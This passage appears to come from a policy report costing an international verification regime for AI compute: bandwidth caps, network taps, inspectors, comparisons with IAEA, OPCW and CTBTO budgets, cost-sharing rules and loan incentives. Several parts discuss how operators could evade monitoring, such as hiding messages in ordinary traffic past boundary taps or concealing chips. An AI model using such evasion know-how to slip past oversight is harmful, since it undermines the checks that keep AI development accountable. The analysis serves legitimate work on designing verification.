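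The bandwidth cap has to be very low to work. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) examined how network speed affects three jobs. Within the range of today's data centres, lower bandwidth greatly slowed a Llama training job on 128 chips but hardly affected a Grok training job on 4,096. A mild cap could therefore hurt small developers and barely affect large ones. Lucid Computing's cap works out to about 14 megabits a second per chip. In a standard Nvidia design, each chip has a 400-gigabit link, which is nearly 30,000 times faster.

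Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. It consists mostly of running the model, so a cap may not stop it. They also did not test research experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation, which a cap might stop by accident. Their software would take engineers only a few weeks to install, but it runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its reports. A version that rivals could trust would need separate hardware.

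### Services that would suffer under a cap

Every operator would notice the cap when loading a new model. Lucid Computing assumes that a leading model occupies about 6 terabytes. Loading it would take 13 hours at 1 gigabit a second and almost 70 days at 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for loading, such as letting a trusted server check the model and pass it on.

Lucid Computing would also restrict each pod to receiving requests and returning answers. Text generation and classification would need little change. Developers would have more trouble with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), live debugging, experimental code and tools that run beside the model. They would have to move much of this work outside the pod.

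Lucid Computing's design could raise costs most for long tasks by AI agents. A model stores its calculations about earlier text in a KV cache so that it does not have to process that text again. The design sends each request to a random pod, so the next step of a task would usually reach a pod without the cache. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes about 100,000 tokens of input with a cache and about 5 million without one. Lucid Computing allows for this extra input when it sets the cap but does not estimate what the extra computing would cost.

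Moving the cache between pods would be too slow. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose cache for a 4,000-token text takes up 10.7 gigabytes. Delivering it within 40 milliseconds requires 2,147 gigabits a second, while at 1 gigabit a second it would take 86 seconds. Some services keep the cache on disk instead, but *DualPath* (2026) identifies the speed of storage links as a bottleneck for agents even without a cap. Negotiators could reduce the damage by exempting storage links, but inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody used them for training.

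Nobody has measured how much paid work falls into these categories, so the 1% loss is a placeholder. If agents accounted for a fifth of output and a cap halved their speed, operators in the sample regime would lose 10% of their revenue, or about $19 billion a year. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If value falls at the same rate when revenue drops, even a permanent 1% loss of revenue would reduce the value of a 100-megawatt site by about $170 million, almost as much as opening it three months late.

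### Guarding secrets during visits

Operators also have to keep inspectors from learning more than the agreement allows. Cankaya's *System Overview* proposes monitoring everyone who enters and every device they touch. It suggests that operators could insist on inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment between visits.

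No published study estimates what these precautions would cost. In the sample regime, four visits a year to every site take 40,000 inspector-days. One escort per inspector, at $1,000 a day, would cost operators $40 million a year. Escorting resident inspectors around the clock would take 5,000 people and cost about $1.25 billion, as much as the inspectors themselves would cost.

A leak could cost far more than the escorts. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 69 million chip-hours, according to Lucid Computing's appendix, and would cost $690 million at the Carnegie study's rental price. A thief who copied the finished model would save that money and might also acquire years of research. States have accepted comparable risks before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each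 other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Whether the losses are worth bearing

Supporters of inspection can argue that these losses are small compared with the harm it might prevent. The *System Overview* sets a ceiling on equipment costs but adds that "huge costs" would be sensible to avoid a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. If such a disaster would cause $10 trillion of damage, a regime that cost operators $2 billion a year would be worthwhile as long as it cut the annual chance of disaster by 0.02 percentage points. The argument is strong if inspections work, but nobody knows how much they would reduce the risk, and a cap that missed reinforcement learning might achieve little.

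Operators and the leading AI states can reply that they would bear most of the losses while everyone shared the benefit. According to the Carnegie study, the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, and China had 14%. If losses followed those shares, a 1% fall in output would cost operators in the United States about $1.4 billion a year and those in China about $260 million. Countries without data centres would lose nothing directly and be equally protected, which gives the two leading states a reason to ask for compensation or fees.

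The burden may be less uneven than these shares suggest. Delay hurts a company partly by reducing its lead over rivals, but it keeps that lead if its rivals face the same delay. Operators could also pass some of the cost on to customers around the world, because limits that made every signatory's chips less productive would make computing scarcer and raise its price.

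## Adding up the budget and comparing it with existing inspectorates

Network taps and inspectors, the parts of the sample regime that can already be priced, would together cost between $1 billion and $5 billion a year. Taps account for most of the cost in nearly every version. The range is wide mainly because nobody yet knows how deep inside a data centre the taps need to reach.

| Cost in the sample regime | One-off price | Cost per year |
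|---|---|---|
| Boundary taps | $0.09 billion | $0.02 billion |
| Storage taps | $2.8 billion to $4.7 billion | $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion |
| Taps between chips | $1.9 billion to $14 billion | $0.4 billion to $2.8 billion |
| All taps | about $5 billion to $19 billion | $1 billion to $3.7 billion |
| Inspectors | none | $0.1 billion to $1.25 billion |
| Taps and inspectors together | | about $1 billion to $5 billion |

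These totals are illustrative. The yearly figures spread the price of the taps over five years without interest, and at 6% interest they would be about a fifth higher. The storage figures assume that sites already have suitable fibre. If every site also needed new transceivers for its storage taps, the one-off price of all taps could exceed $21 billion.

These totals exclude operators' lost output. Scheduled checks might cost operators $12 million a year in idle chip time, while a permanent 1% loss of output would cost $1.9 billion. A strict bandwidth cap could therefore cost more than the cheaper combinations of taps and inspectors.

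The table also leaves out everything that has no published price, including verification clusters, cameras, installation, the search for undeclared sites, and a headquarters with analysts, lawyers and accountants.

### Which assumption moves the total most

This estimate starts from a reference version of the regime so that assumptions can be changed one at a time. It assumes boundary taps, storage taps costing 0.4% of each site's value, and taps between pods but not inside them. It also assumes that 800 inspectors visit every site four times a year. The taps cost $5.7 billion and last five years, so they cost $1.13 billion a year, and the inspectors add $0.2 billion a year. The total is $1.33 billion a year, or about $67 per chip, compared with the roughly $9,300 a year that the operator writes off on the same chip.

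| Assumption changed | Lower total per year | Higher total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the taps | $0.2 billion (boundary only) | $3.8 billion (inside pods as well) |
| Number of chips | $1.1 billion (United States and China only) | $3.3 billion (50 million chips) |
| Life of the equipment | $0.8 billion (ten years) | $2.1 billion (three years) |
| Inspectors | $1.2 billion (400, visiting) | $2.4 billion (5,000, resident) |

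The depth of the taps matters most, and the right depth depends partly on how much hidden communication taps at the site's boundary would miss, which engineers could test. If nobody carries data in or out by hand, every instruction to the chips and every result has to cross that boundary, so perfect taps there would be enough. But an operator could hide messages in ordinary traffic. Cankaya estimates that boundary taps would still let through very roughly 100 bits a second of hidden communication, and considers the lack of tests on real traffic the most important unknown about relying on these taps alone.

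At 100 bits a second, smuggling out a 6-terabyte model would take about 15,000 years, but a megabyte of instructions would get through in less than a day. If tests confirmed the estimate and negotiators accepted the remaining risk, the reference version could omit other taps that cost $1.1 billion a year. Spending a few million dollars on those tests first seems clearly worthwhile.

The cheaper internal taps may also be less useful than they seem. Cankaya points out that a pod of Google's TPUs can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could finish without any data crossing a tap between pods. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. For pods like these, inspectors would have to rely on boundary and storage taps or pay for access inside the pod, which is harder than in the Nvidia pods on which these prices are based.

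With a stock of 50 million chips, close to the world's present total, the whole bill would be 2.5 times as large if sites stayed the same size. If the extra chips went into larger sites instead, the number of inspection visits would not rise and the total would be $3.0 billion. Both figures may be too high, because tap costs are calculated as a share of the hardware's value and newer chips cost less per unit of computing.

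A short equipment life is plausible, since taps have to keep up with the links they monitor. According to Cankaya, taps on the next generation of optical links will probably need amplifiers, which cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per recorded link. If operators replaced the taps along with their chips every four years, the reference version would cost $1.6 billion a year.

Taps account for 85% of the cost in the reference version. Inspectors cost more than taps if the regime uses only boundary taps, which cost $18 million a year, compared with $100 million for even the cheapest visiting arrangement. Inspectors also cost more if they are at every site around the clock and there are no taps inside the pods. With taps inside the pods, equipment costs $3.6 billion a year, more than even 5,000 resident inspectors.

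### What existing inspectorates spend

Three bodies offer a comparison. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and the destruction of chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of sensors, although its treaty is not yet in force.

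The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million to run nuclear verification. The OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million for the same year, including €33.2 million for verification. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its 2026 budget as $139.3 million, a total calculated by counting each euro as one dollar. At €0.856 to the dollar, a rate the CTBTO used in July 2025, the budget is about $149 million. The table below converts all three budgets at that rate.

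| Body | Budget for 2026 | Verification | Staff | Sites and inspections | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | $517 million | $200 million | About 280 inspectors in 2021 | More than 3,000 field activities a year at over 1,300 locations | About $67,000 per activity |
| OPCW | $97 million | $39 million | Not given in the budget decision | 210 industry inspections | Up to $185,000 per inspection |
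| CTBTO | $149 million | About four fifths of spending since 1997 | 325, including 218 in verification | 293 certified monitoring stations | About $510,000 per station |

Each average is the verification budget divided by the number of activities or inspections, except the CTBTO's, which is its whole budget divided by its number of stations. The averages are only roughly comparable. The OPCW's verification budget also pays for work other than the 210 industry inspections, so each inspection costs less than the average. The CTBTO cannot carry out real on-site inspections until its treaty enters into force. Host countries maintain its auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the planned network, so its budget omits most of the cost of their upkeep.

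The 800 inspectors in the reference version would cost about as much as the IAEA's entire verification programme. This fits Baker's conclusion that inspecting chips need not cost much more than inspecting nuclear plants. But Baker counted only the funding of inspections and the interruptions to facilities, and treated the cost of monitoring hardware as a separate problem for research to reduce. With the taps included, the reference version would cost nearly seven times the IAEA's verification budget, and the most expensive version in the first table would cost about 25 times that budget.

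The IAEA also differs in spending most of its money on staff. Salaries and benefits take 74% of its operating budget, while equipment, including software and other intangible assets, takes 4%. Its regular budget includes €6 million a year for major investments but does not fund another €28.2 million of investment planned for 2026. An inspectorate financed in the same way could pay 800 inspectors but could not buy $5.7 billion of taps, so the agreement would need to create a separate fund or require someone else to buy them.

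### What the test-ban network shows about equipment

The CTBTO is the closest precedent for a regime based on equipment. Its treaty calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the fund for installing and upgrading stations received $557.6 million between 1997 and 2025. That comes to about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations installed by mid-2025, without adjusting for inflation.

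The CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on IMS operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 October 2015* gives a larger figure, calling the network a "one billion-dollar-investment", but provides no breakdown. The fund is the better guide to the price of the stations. Even the cheapest full set of taps in the sample regime would cost more than eight times as much as the fund, and the most expensive about 34 times as much.

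Installing the stations took only 18% of the CTBTO's total budget over those 29 years. For every dollar it put into the fund, the CTBTO spent about $3.50 on other verification work, such as running the stations, sending their data to Vienna and analysing it. In 2025, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support. Taps should be easier to maintain, since they would sit in guarded buildings with technicians on hand instead of on remote islands, but a budget that leaves out repairs would still be too low.

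Old equipment is another problem. The CTBTO has kept major equipment running longer than planned and now warns that this can't continue. Pérez Campos, of its preparatory commission, describes a strategy for working through the backlog of replacements based on how long each component should last. In 2025 member states gave up $12.4 million of a cash surplus due back to them, and $9.9 million of it went to sustaining the stations. An AI inspectorate under similar pressure might well assume a ten-year life for its taps to make its budget look better, whether or not the taps could still read the traffic by then.

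### Putting rough prices on the missing parts

The cost of the office work behind inspections can be estimated roughly from the IAEA's spending. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, which puts the cost of its verification programme at about $14,000 per field day. At that rate, the sample regime's 40,000 days of visits a year would cost about $570 million. The inspectors themselves account for $200 million of this, leaving $370 million as a plausible allowance for analysts, laboratories, computer systems and management.

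Support staff would probably be a modest part of that, judging by the CTBTO, which employs about one person in administration, law and similar work for every two in verification. At the same ratio, 800 inspectors would need about 390 support staff, costing roughly $100 million at $250,000 each.

But the OPCW's budget suggests that $370 million may be too high an estimate. The OPCW plans 241 industry inspections in 2027, 31 more than in 2026, while its preliminary verification budget rises by less than €1 million. Each extra inspection would cost about €31,000, a fifth of the average. Price changes and other work affect the comparison, but much of an inspectorate's cost appears to be fixed. If so, a body doing nearly three times as much fieldwork as the IAEA would not need three times as many analysts and managers, and cutting a few visits would save little.

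With this allowance and the assumed prices from earlier sections, the missing parts of the reference version would cost roughly the following each year:

- $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion for verification clusters, cameras and the drives that hold a year of boundary records, again spread over five years.
- $1.7 billion to $2.7 billion for installation, spares and physical security, if these cost as much as all the equipment.
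- $0.4 billion for analysts and headquarters.
- Up to $0.2 billion for the search for undeclared sites.

Together, these allowances would raise the total from $1.33 billion to between $4 billion and $6 billion a year. The allowance for installation is the largest and also the weakest, because it isn't based on a quote from anyone who would do the work. Record-keeping would also be on a much larger scale than at the CTBTO, which distributes about 14 terabytes of data and products a year. An AI site with 100,000 chips could have to keep more than a million terabytes.

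The $1.33 billion is therefore better read as a minimum. So is the $118 million a year for the cheapest version, which uses boundary taps and 400 visiting inspectors. That figure is less than the CTBTO's budget, but it leaves out the clusters an inspectorate would need to check the records and the office it would need to run the visits.

### The same bill beside the industry's spending

As an illustration, assume that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest $740 billion in 2026, most of it in AI data centres.

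At that pace, the four companies would spend about $2 billion a day. They would spend as much as the IAEA's yearly budget in about six hours, and as much as the reference version's $1.33 billion in about 16 hours. Even at $6 billion a year, inspection would cost less than 1% of the companies' yearly investment. Buying all the taps at once would cost between 0.6% and 2.5% of it.

The regime would cost a lot compared with the IAEA's budget but little compared with the industry's spending, because AI hardware is so expensive. An average site in the sample regime is worth $1.86 billion, more than three and a half times the IAEA's yearly budget. Equipment that costs even 1% as much as the hardware it monitors will therefore be very expensive by the standards of international organisations, but operators will regard it as a minor part of the construction cost.

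The IAEA's small budget is better evidence of how hard it is to raise money from governments than of what inspection is worth, so the comparison can't show that the regime is unaffordable. The budget reflects what 180 member states were willing to approve, and for 2026 they left it unchanged instead of adding the 3.8% the IAEA had proposed for rising prices. The IAEA lists a further €51 million of verification work and investment for 2026 that the regular budget does not fund. Members also don't pay everything they approve, and the EU has complained of €124.2 million in outstanding contributions.

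The comparison with the industry is just as limited. Companies invest in data centres because they expect to earn the money back, and they would earn nothing directly from an inspectorate. Governments have no automatic claim on the money companies invest, and most potential signatories have no AI industry of comparable size to tax. A bill equal to 0.2% of corporate investment could still be a large new expense for a foreign ministry, so its affordability depends partly on who pays.

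A fairer comparison would measure each inspectorate's budget against the revenue of the industry it inspects. Baker puts nuclear energy sales at 0.4% of gross world product, or about $440 billion a year if world product is $110 trillion. The IAEA's verification budget is about 0.05% of that. If every site in the sample regime earned revenue at the rate in the Carnegie study, the total would be about $475 billion a year. The reference version would cost 0.3% of that, or around 1% with the missing parts included. By this illustrative measure, inspection would be at least six times as heavy a burden on AI as on nuclear power, though still a small one. Governments could reasonably prefer a regime at this cost that reliably caught large violations to a much cheaper one that did not.

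## Dividing the bill among states and companies

International bodies have either divided inspection costs among states by national income or charged the inspected state, and under some treaties each side pays its own inspectors. An AI agreement could also charge data centre operators. The choice of method matters most to the two largest AI powers, because it could shift about $350 million of a $1 billion yearly bill from one to the other.

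In the reference version of the sample regime, $1 billion a year would more than cover the inspectors, analysts, headquarters and search for undeclared sites. It would not cover taps and other equipment, which someone other than the inspectorate may buy. The ways this section divides the $1 billion are illustrative.

### Contributions by national income

An assessed contribution is the share of an international body's budget that a member must pay. The UN General Assembly sets each state's share of the UN budget according to its capacity to pay, and other bodies adjust the rates to fit their own membership. For 2025 to 2027, the US rate is 22%, China's is 20.004% and the lowest is 0.001%. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) uses these rates to divide €80.0 million among 193 states. The United States owes €17.6 million, Malawi €2,425 and the smallest payers €800 each.

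The IAEA's statute also ties members' contributions to the principles the UN uses to assess its own members. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the US base rate at 25% and cuts most other members' UN rates by about 4%, which puts China at 19.2%. Together the two countries owe about 44% of the €439.0 million due for 2026, or €194 million. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in a commentary on the agency's finances, put their combined share at 45%.

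Poorer members of the IAEA used to get a discount on the part of its budget that pays for inspections. Inspection costs rose sharply after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and developing countries complained that they were paying to inspect an industry that mostly belonged to rich ones. According to *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay 2016), from 1971 the IAEA "shielded" members whose income per person was less than a third of the average for the ten richest, and the richest members made up the difference. By 2015 the discount saved shielded members €6.1 million a year. China alone saved almost €1.8 million, while the United States paid about €2 million extra.

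The IAEA had already decided to end its discounts on inspection payments. *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000), an IAEA resolution, divided the members that received them into four groups and raised their payments in yearly steps over 7 to 25 years. Only the least developed countries still have a discount, and in 2026 they pay 88% of their normal rate. This saves a state with Malawi's UN rate about €600 a year. Because the resolution also froze the groups, Greece still had to pay in full after its income collapsed, while Saudi Arabia, by then much richer, kept its discount. Chips can move between countries faster than incomes change, so an AI agreement that offered discounts would do better to recalculate them every year.

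Income-based shares give a state no financial reason to hide chips or turn inspectors away, since neither affects its bill. But they let a state pass most of the cost of inspecting its sites on to other states. Findlay reports that inspections in Iran cost the IAEA about €12.1 million more than Iran contributed, while Italy, which has no nuclear power plants, was a large net contributor.

### Charging the state under inspection

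Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, requires a state that possesses chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. The state must also pay for the checks on their storage and destruction "unless the Executive Council decides otherwise". According to IAI, an Italian research institute, the state pays partly by reimbursing the OPCW for the cost of inspections. These payments end once the weapons are gone, so the rule rewards states for destroying them.

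AI data centres are more like ordinary chemical plants than stocks of banned weapons, because their operators would be allowed to keep the chips. The OPCW pays for inspecting the chemical industry from its own budget, and member states' assessed contributions cover about 97% of that budget in 2026. An AI agreement could still charge the owner in narrower cases, such as when inspectors supervise the destruction of banned chips or return to a site after finding a violation.

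The United Nations paid for weapons inspections in Iraq from the country's oil revenue. Under the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under UN control, 0.8% of the revenue went to the inspectorate, UNMOVIC, according to UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency*. *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the programme's oil revenue at more than $67 billion. A constant 0.8% share of that would be about $540 million.

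This gave the inspectors a secure income, but the states that controlled the spending did not have to pay for it. The Washington Times (2005) reported that in July 2005, two years after the US-led invasion, UNMOVIC was still spending $1 million of Iraq's money a month, although nobody had found any banned weapons. The inspection account held $121.1 million at the end of June, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 November 2005 from the Secretary-General* (2005), enough for ten more years at that rate. Iraq had no choice because the Security Council had imposed the arrangement. A state that is free to stay out of an AI agreement would probably want a cap on what it could owe.

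### Leaving each side to pay its own inspectors

Under the arms treaties between the United States and Russia, each government employs its own inspectors and sends them to the other's bases, so there is no common inspection budget to divide. This is reasonable when both sides have similar arsenals, because each has about as much to inspect as the other.

The United States has far more chips than China. Suppose the sample regime's sites were distributed like the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, with 360 in the United States and 50 in China. In the reference version, inspectors cost $400,000 a year per site. China would therefore pay $144 million a year to inspect American sites, about seven times the $20 million the United States would pay to inspect Chinese ones. China could reduce its bill by visiting less often, but it would then know less about what the American chips were doing.

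An advantage of the arrangement is that neither side can cut off the other's inspectors by withholding money. But other countries would have to send their own teams or trust what the two rivals told them. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. If states already check each other's weapons well enough under a separate agreement, the OPCW can limit itself to complementary checks, which all members pay for according to the UN scale of assessments. The United States and China could likewise inspect each other at their own expense, while a small international staff funded by all signatories monitored the results.

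### Charging operators

The closest nuclear equivalent of an operator fee is a proposed levy on nuclear electricity, which the IAEA has not adopted. Findlay cites a calculation that a levy of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised $360 million in 2014. But electricity output is a poor measure of how much inspection is needed. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and would have paid nothing, although IAEA safeguards still applied to them. A fee on chip-hours would have the same flaw, since inspectors have to check idle chips too. Charging operators for the chips they hold would make more sense.

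An annual fee of $50 per chip would raise $1 billion from the sample regime's 20 million chips, or about 0.2% of what the sites might earn. A flat fee of $2 million per site would raise the same amount but spread the burden far less evenly. A data centre with 700,000 chips would pay less than $3 per chip, while one with 100 would pay $20,000 per chip, close to the price of an H100. A $50 fee per device would work out to $250 per H100-equivalent for an older TPU v5e but only $20 for a B200, so a fee per H100-equivalent would be fairer.

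Another option is to collect the money when chips are sold. Findlay describes a proposal by Thomas Shea, a nuclear safeguards expert, to include the cost of safeguards in the price of new reactors. If buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as the recent growth rate implies, a one-off charge of about $30 on each would raise $1 billion. That income would fall whenever sales did, but inspectors would still have to check all the chips already installed.

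Voluntary fees from companies are unlikely to be enough. Companies that join the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative pay a yearly fee based on their assets. Yet Findlay found that the private sector provided only $5.5 million, or 2.5%, of the programme's budget in 2012, including project funding.

### Dividing $1 billion among four states

Suppose the agreement has four members: the United States, China, a middle-income state with some data centres and a poor state with none. The middle-income state has Malaysia's UN rate and an assumed 1% of the world's AI chips. The poor state has Malawi's UN rate. The United States has 72% of the chips and China 10%, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The four members' shares total less than 100% of both the UN scale and the chips, so each set has to be scaled up to 100%.

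| Rule | United States | China | Middle-income state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By national income | $520 million | $473 million | $7.7 million | $71,000 |
| By share of chips | $867 million | $120 million | $12 million | nothing |
| Equally | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Half by income, half by chips | $694 million | $297 million | $9.9 million | $35,000 |

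Equal division would cost the United States the least, but the poor state could not afford its share, which would be almost 90,000 times what Malawi owes the OPCW. The main dispute would be over whether to divide the bill by income or by chips. If members paid by income rather than by chips, the United States would pay about $348 million a year less and China about $352 million more. The United States would still pay more than two thirds of the bill if members split the difference, which looks like the obvious compromise.

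The middle-income state would pay more if costs were divided by chips rather than by income, but its share would also depend on whether the agreement counted chips by location or by owner. If American companies owned many of the chips on its territory, counting by owner would shift much of its $12 million bill to the United States.

Wider membership changes the result more than any compromise among the four. If all 193 OPCW members joined and paid at OPCW rates, the United States would owe $220 million, China $202 million, Malaysia $3.3 million and Malawi about $30,000. The other 189 members would pay the remaining $575 million. An income-based rule therefore gives the United States a strong reason to recruit members, even those with no chips.

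Under any of these rules, either taxpayers or companies could end up paying. The United States could recover its $520 million by charging American operators about $36 for each of the 14.4 million chips that make up its 72% share in the sample regime.

### Chips or income

The case for charging by chips is that whoever creates the need for inspection should pay for it. But chips are only an approximate measure of that need. Ten sites the size of New Carlisle would pay 35% of the sample regime's bill but need only 2% of the visits.

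Charging by the chip also gives states a reason to declare fewer chips, but at $50 per chip per year the incentive is small. Hiding 10,000 chips would save $500,000 a year on hardware worth $465 million, so a state that did it would almost certainly have a stronger motive. Because few companies make the chips, the inspectorate could also base bills on manufacturers' sales records instead of owners' declarations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting only states with a certified regime import advanced chips. Under that rule, a state whose declaration didn't match the sellers' records would risk losing its next shipment. Smuggled chips, or chips from a domestic manufacturer that hid its output, could still escape the charge.

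Charging by the number of inspections would be worse. A Cuban paper in the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990) listed days of inspection, along with the number of nuclear plants, among the factors that might determine a state's share. Operators who paid by the day would save money by keeping inspectors out or hurrying them, and they would have good reason to suspect a short-staffed inspectorate of adding visits to raise income.

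Dividing the bill by national income is a familiar method, but it charges states that have no chips. Under the OPCW's membership and rates, the United States and China would pay 42% of the bill while holding 82% of the chips. Japan would owe $70 million a year and Germany $57.5 million. Supporters can reply that everyone benefits if inspection prevents a catastrophe, and that states helping to pay for the inspectorate have a better claim to a say in running it. The poorest states would owe very little.

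The reply is sound for the poorest states but weaker for middle-income states, which would probably ask for something in return. Developing countries at the IAEA have long demanded that spending on technical assistance rise along with spending on inspections. An AI inspectorate funded in this way could face similar demands for access to chips or models, and meeting them might cost more than the contributions would bring in.

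### Leverage and independence

Any state that pays a large share of the budget can threaten to withhold its payment. Carlson and Tilemann say that late payments by the United States and China "amount to bullying behaviour" and could distort the IAEA's priorities. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United States owes 22% of the budget and had paid nothing for the year by the end of August, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026).

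One way to protect the inspectorate from its largest payer is to cap each member's share of the bill. The constitution of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development body, sets the cap at 25%. With four members, that cap would require an equal split. In a worldwide agreement that charged members by their chips, it would cut the US bill from $720 million to $250 million, and the other members would have to pay an extra $470 million. Negotiators therefore can't fully protect the inspectorate from its largest payer and also make each state pay in proportion to its chips.

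Voluntary contributions also give donors influence, because donors often choose what their money pays for. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, shows that the regular budget proposed for 2024 and 2025 made up only 57% of the money the IAEA expected to have. But the agency does not use voluntary money for inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. An AI inspectorate could copy this rule to stop a donor from paying for inspectors to visit its rival, but the number of inspectors would then depend entirely on a regular budget that members are reluctant to increase.

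Company fees raise the same problem in a more concentrated form. The five American companies that hold 71% of the world's AI compute would pay about $710 million of a $1 billion fee. Google alone would pay roughly $250 million, as much as a state at the 25% limit would pay.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that companies opting in to AI audits in the United States pay fees to a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so a company could not choose or directly pay its own auditor. An international inspectorate could assign auditors the same way, but participation would have to be mandatory, since the operators with the most to hide would otherwise stay out. Assigning auditors also would not protect the inspectorate's funding if a company threatened to stop paying.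 It would probably be best for governments to collect the fee as a tax and owe the inspectorate a fixed amount whether or not their companies pay. The inspectorate would then depend on states for its funding, as existing ones do, and companies would still bear the cost.

### Who buys and owns the equipment

Equipment needs its own rule because its upfront cost is so high. If 193 states bought the reference version's $5.7 billion of taps through contributions at OPCW rates, the United States would owe $1.25 billion and China $1.15 billion before routine monitoring began. If operators bought the taps, they would pay an average of $11.4 million per site, or 0.6% of the average site's value, and could include the expense in their construction budgets. Operators also decide when to upgrade the links, so making them pay for compatible taps would discourage changes that are expensive to monitor.

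Inspectors may distrust taps bought by the operator or its government, and operators may distrust taps from the inspectorate. If the inspectorate bought the taps, it would also own property in countries that might leave the agreement. In the sample regime, about $4.1 billion worth of taps would be in the United States.

One party can buy the equipment without controlling it. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires monitoring with on-site instruments and makes the state that has the weapons pay for verification, but the instruments serve the OPCW's inspectors. An AI agreement could make operators buy approved models built from commercial parts, as in Cankaya's design, and order 10% more than they need. Each side would then choose some at random to take apart, and both would seal the rest. The extra units would cost about $1.1 million at the average site, a small expense compared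 with a dispute over whether the taps can be trusted.

Verification clusters are harder to share, because Cankaya's plan calls for three at each site, each trusted by a different party. At the assumed price, each cluster would cost about $1.5 million. If China had to provide one at each of 360 American sites and the United States had to provide one at each of 50 Chinese sites, China would pay $540 million and the United States $75 million. A common fund would remove this imbalance, as long as each side could still choose its own supplier. States whose operators could not afford their share of the equipment at the start might need to borrow it.

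## Using loans to bring states into the regime

A state that is short of money could borrow to buy the taps, cameras and other equipment an AI agreement requires. A richer state could also offer cheap finance for chips, power or a whole data centre, on condition that the borrower joins the agreement and admits inspectors. Loan diplomacy here means using credit to persuade a state to join the agreement or comply with it.

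No published proposal for a compute treaty appears to include a lending scheme, so the evidence has to come from older agreements and from the finance that governments now offer for AI exports. Loans are unlikely to sway the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because together they hold about 82% of the chips and can pay for their own. Loans might sway states that hope to host data centres and could otherwise do so outside the regime.

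### A loan from offer to recall

Suppose a state wants a data centre that costs $1 billion. At the sample regime's price of $46,500 per chip, including the building, that would pay for about 21,500 chips. A foreign lender offers the money at a below-market rate. The contract's inspection clause requires the operator to declare its chips and fit taps, and the government to admit inspectors. The inspectorate should decide whether they have complied, since a lender might overlook a breach to protect its repayments or allege one for unrelated political reasons.

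The lender then pays in stages. It could pay for the building and power supply first, release more money once inspectors have checked the wiring and taps, and pay for the chips last. At $25,000 each, the chips cost about $540 million, so the lender would still hold more than half the money when the inspectors made their decision.

If the operator later shuts inspectors out, the inspectorate reports a breach and sets a deadline for fixing it. Once the deadline passes, the lender can raise the interest rate to the market level or, as a last resort, recall the loan, demanding the whole remaining debt at once. A government willing to expel inspectors may also be willing to default, which weakens the threat of recall.

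### KEDO and the North Korean reactors

The most complete precedent is a plan to lend North Korea the money for two nuclear reactors. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors by about 2003 and arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Aoki (2017) explains in *KEDO* that the waste from light-water reactors is harder to divert to weapons, and that North Korea would have had to buy fuel for them abroad.

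Japan, South Korea and the United States set up the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in 1995. According to USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), a US government fact sheet, North Korea would repay the cost of each reactor without interest over the 20 years after its completion. It would owe nothing for the first three years and could pay in goods. If the market rate were 6%, about half the value of such a loan would be a gift, even if the borrower repaid it in full.

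KEDO tied delivery of the reactors to inspections. When North Korea signed the supply agreement, it had to let the IAEA resume routine inspections outside the frozen sites. Before it could receive the key nuclear components, it had to comply fully with its IAEA safeguards agreement, including settling questions about the plutonium it had already made. It was to start dismantling its old reactors when the first new one was complete.

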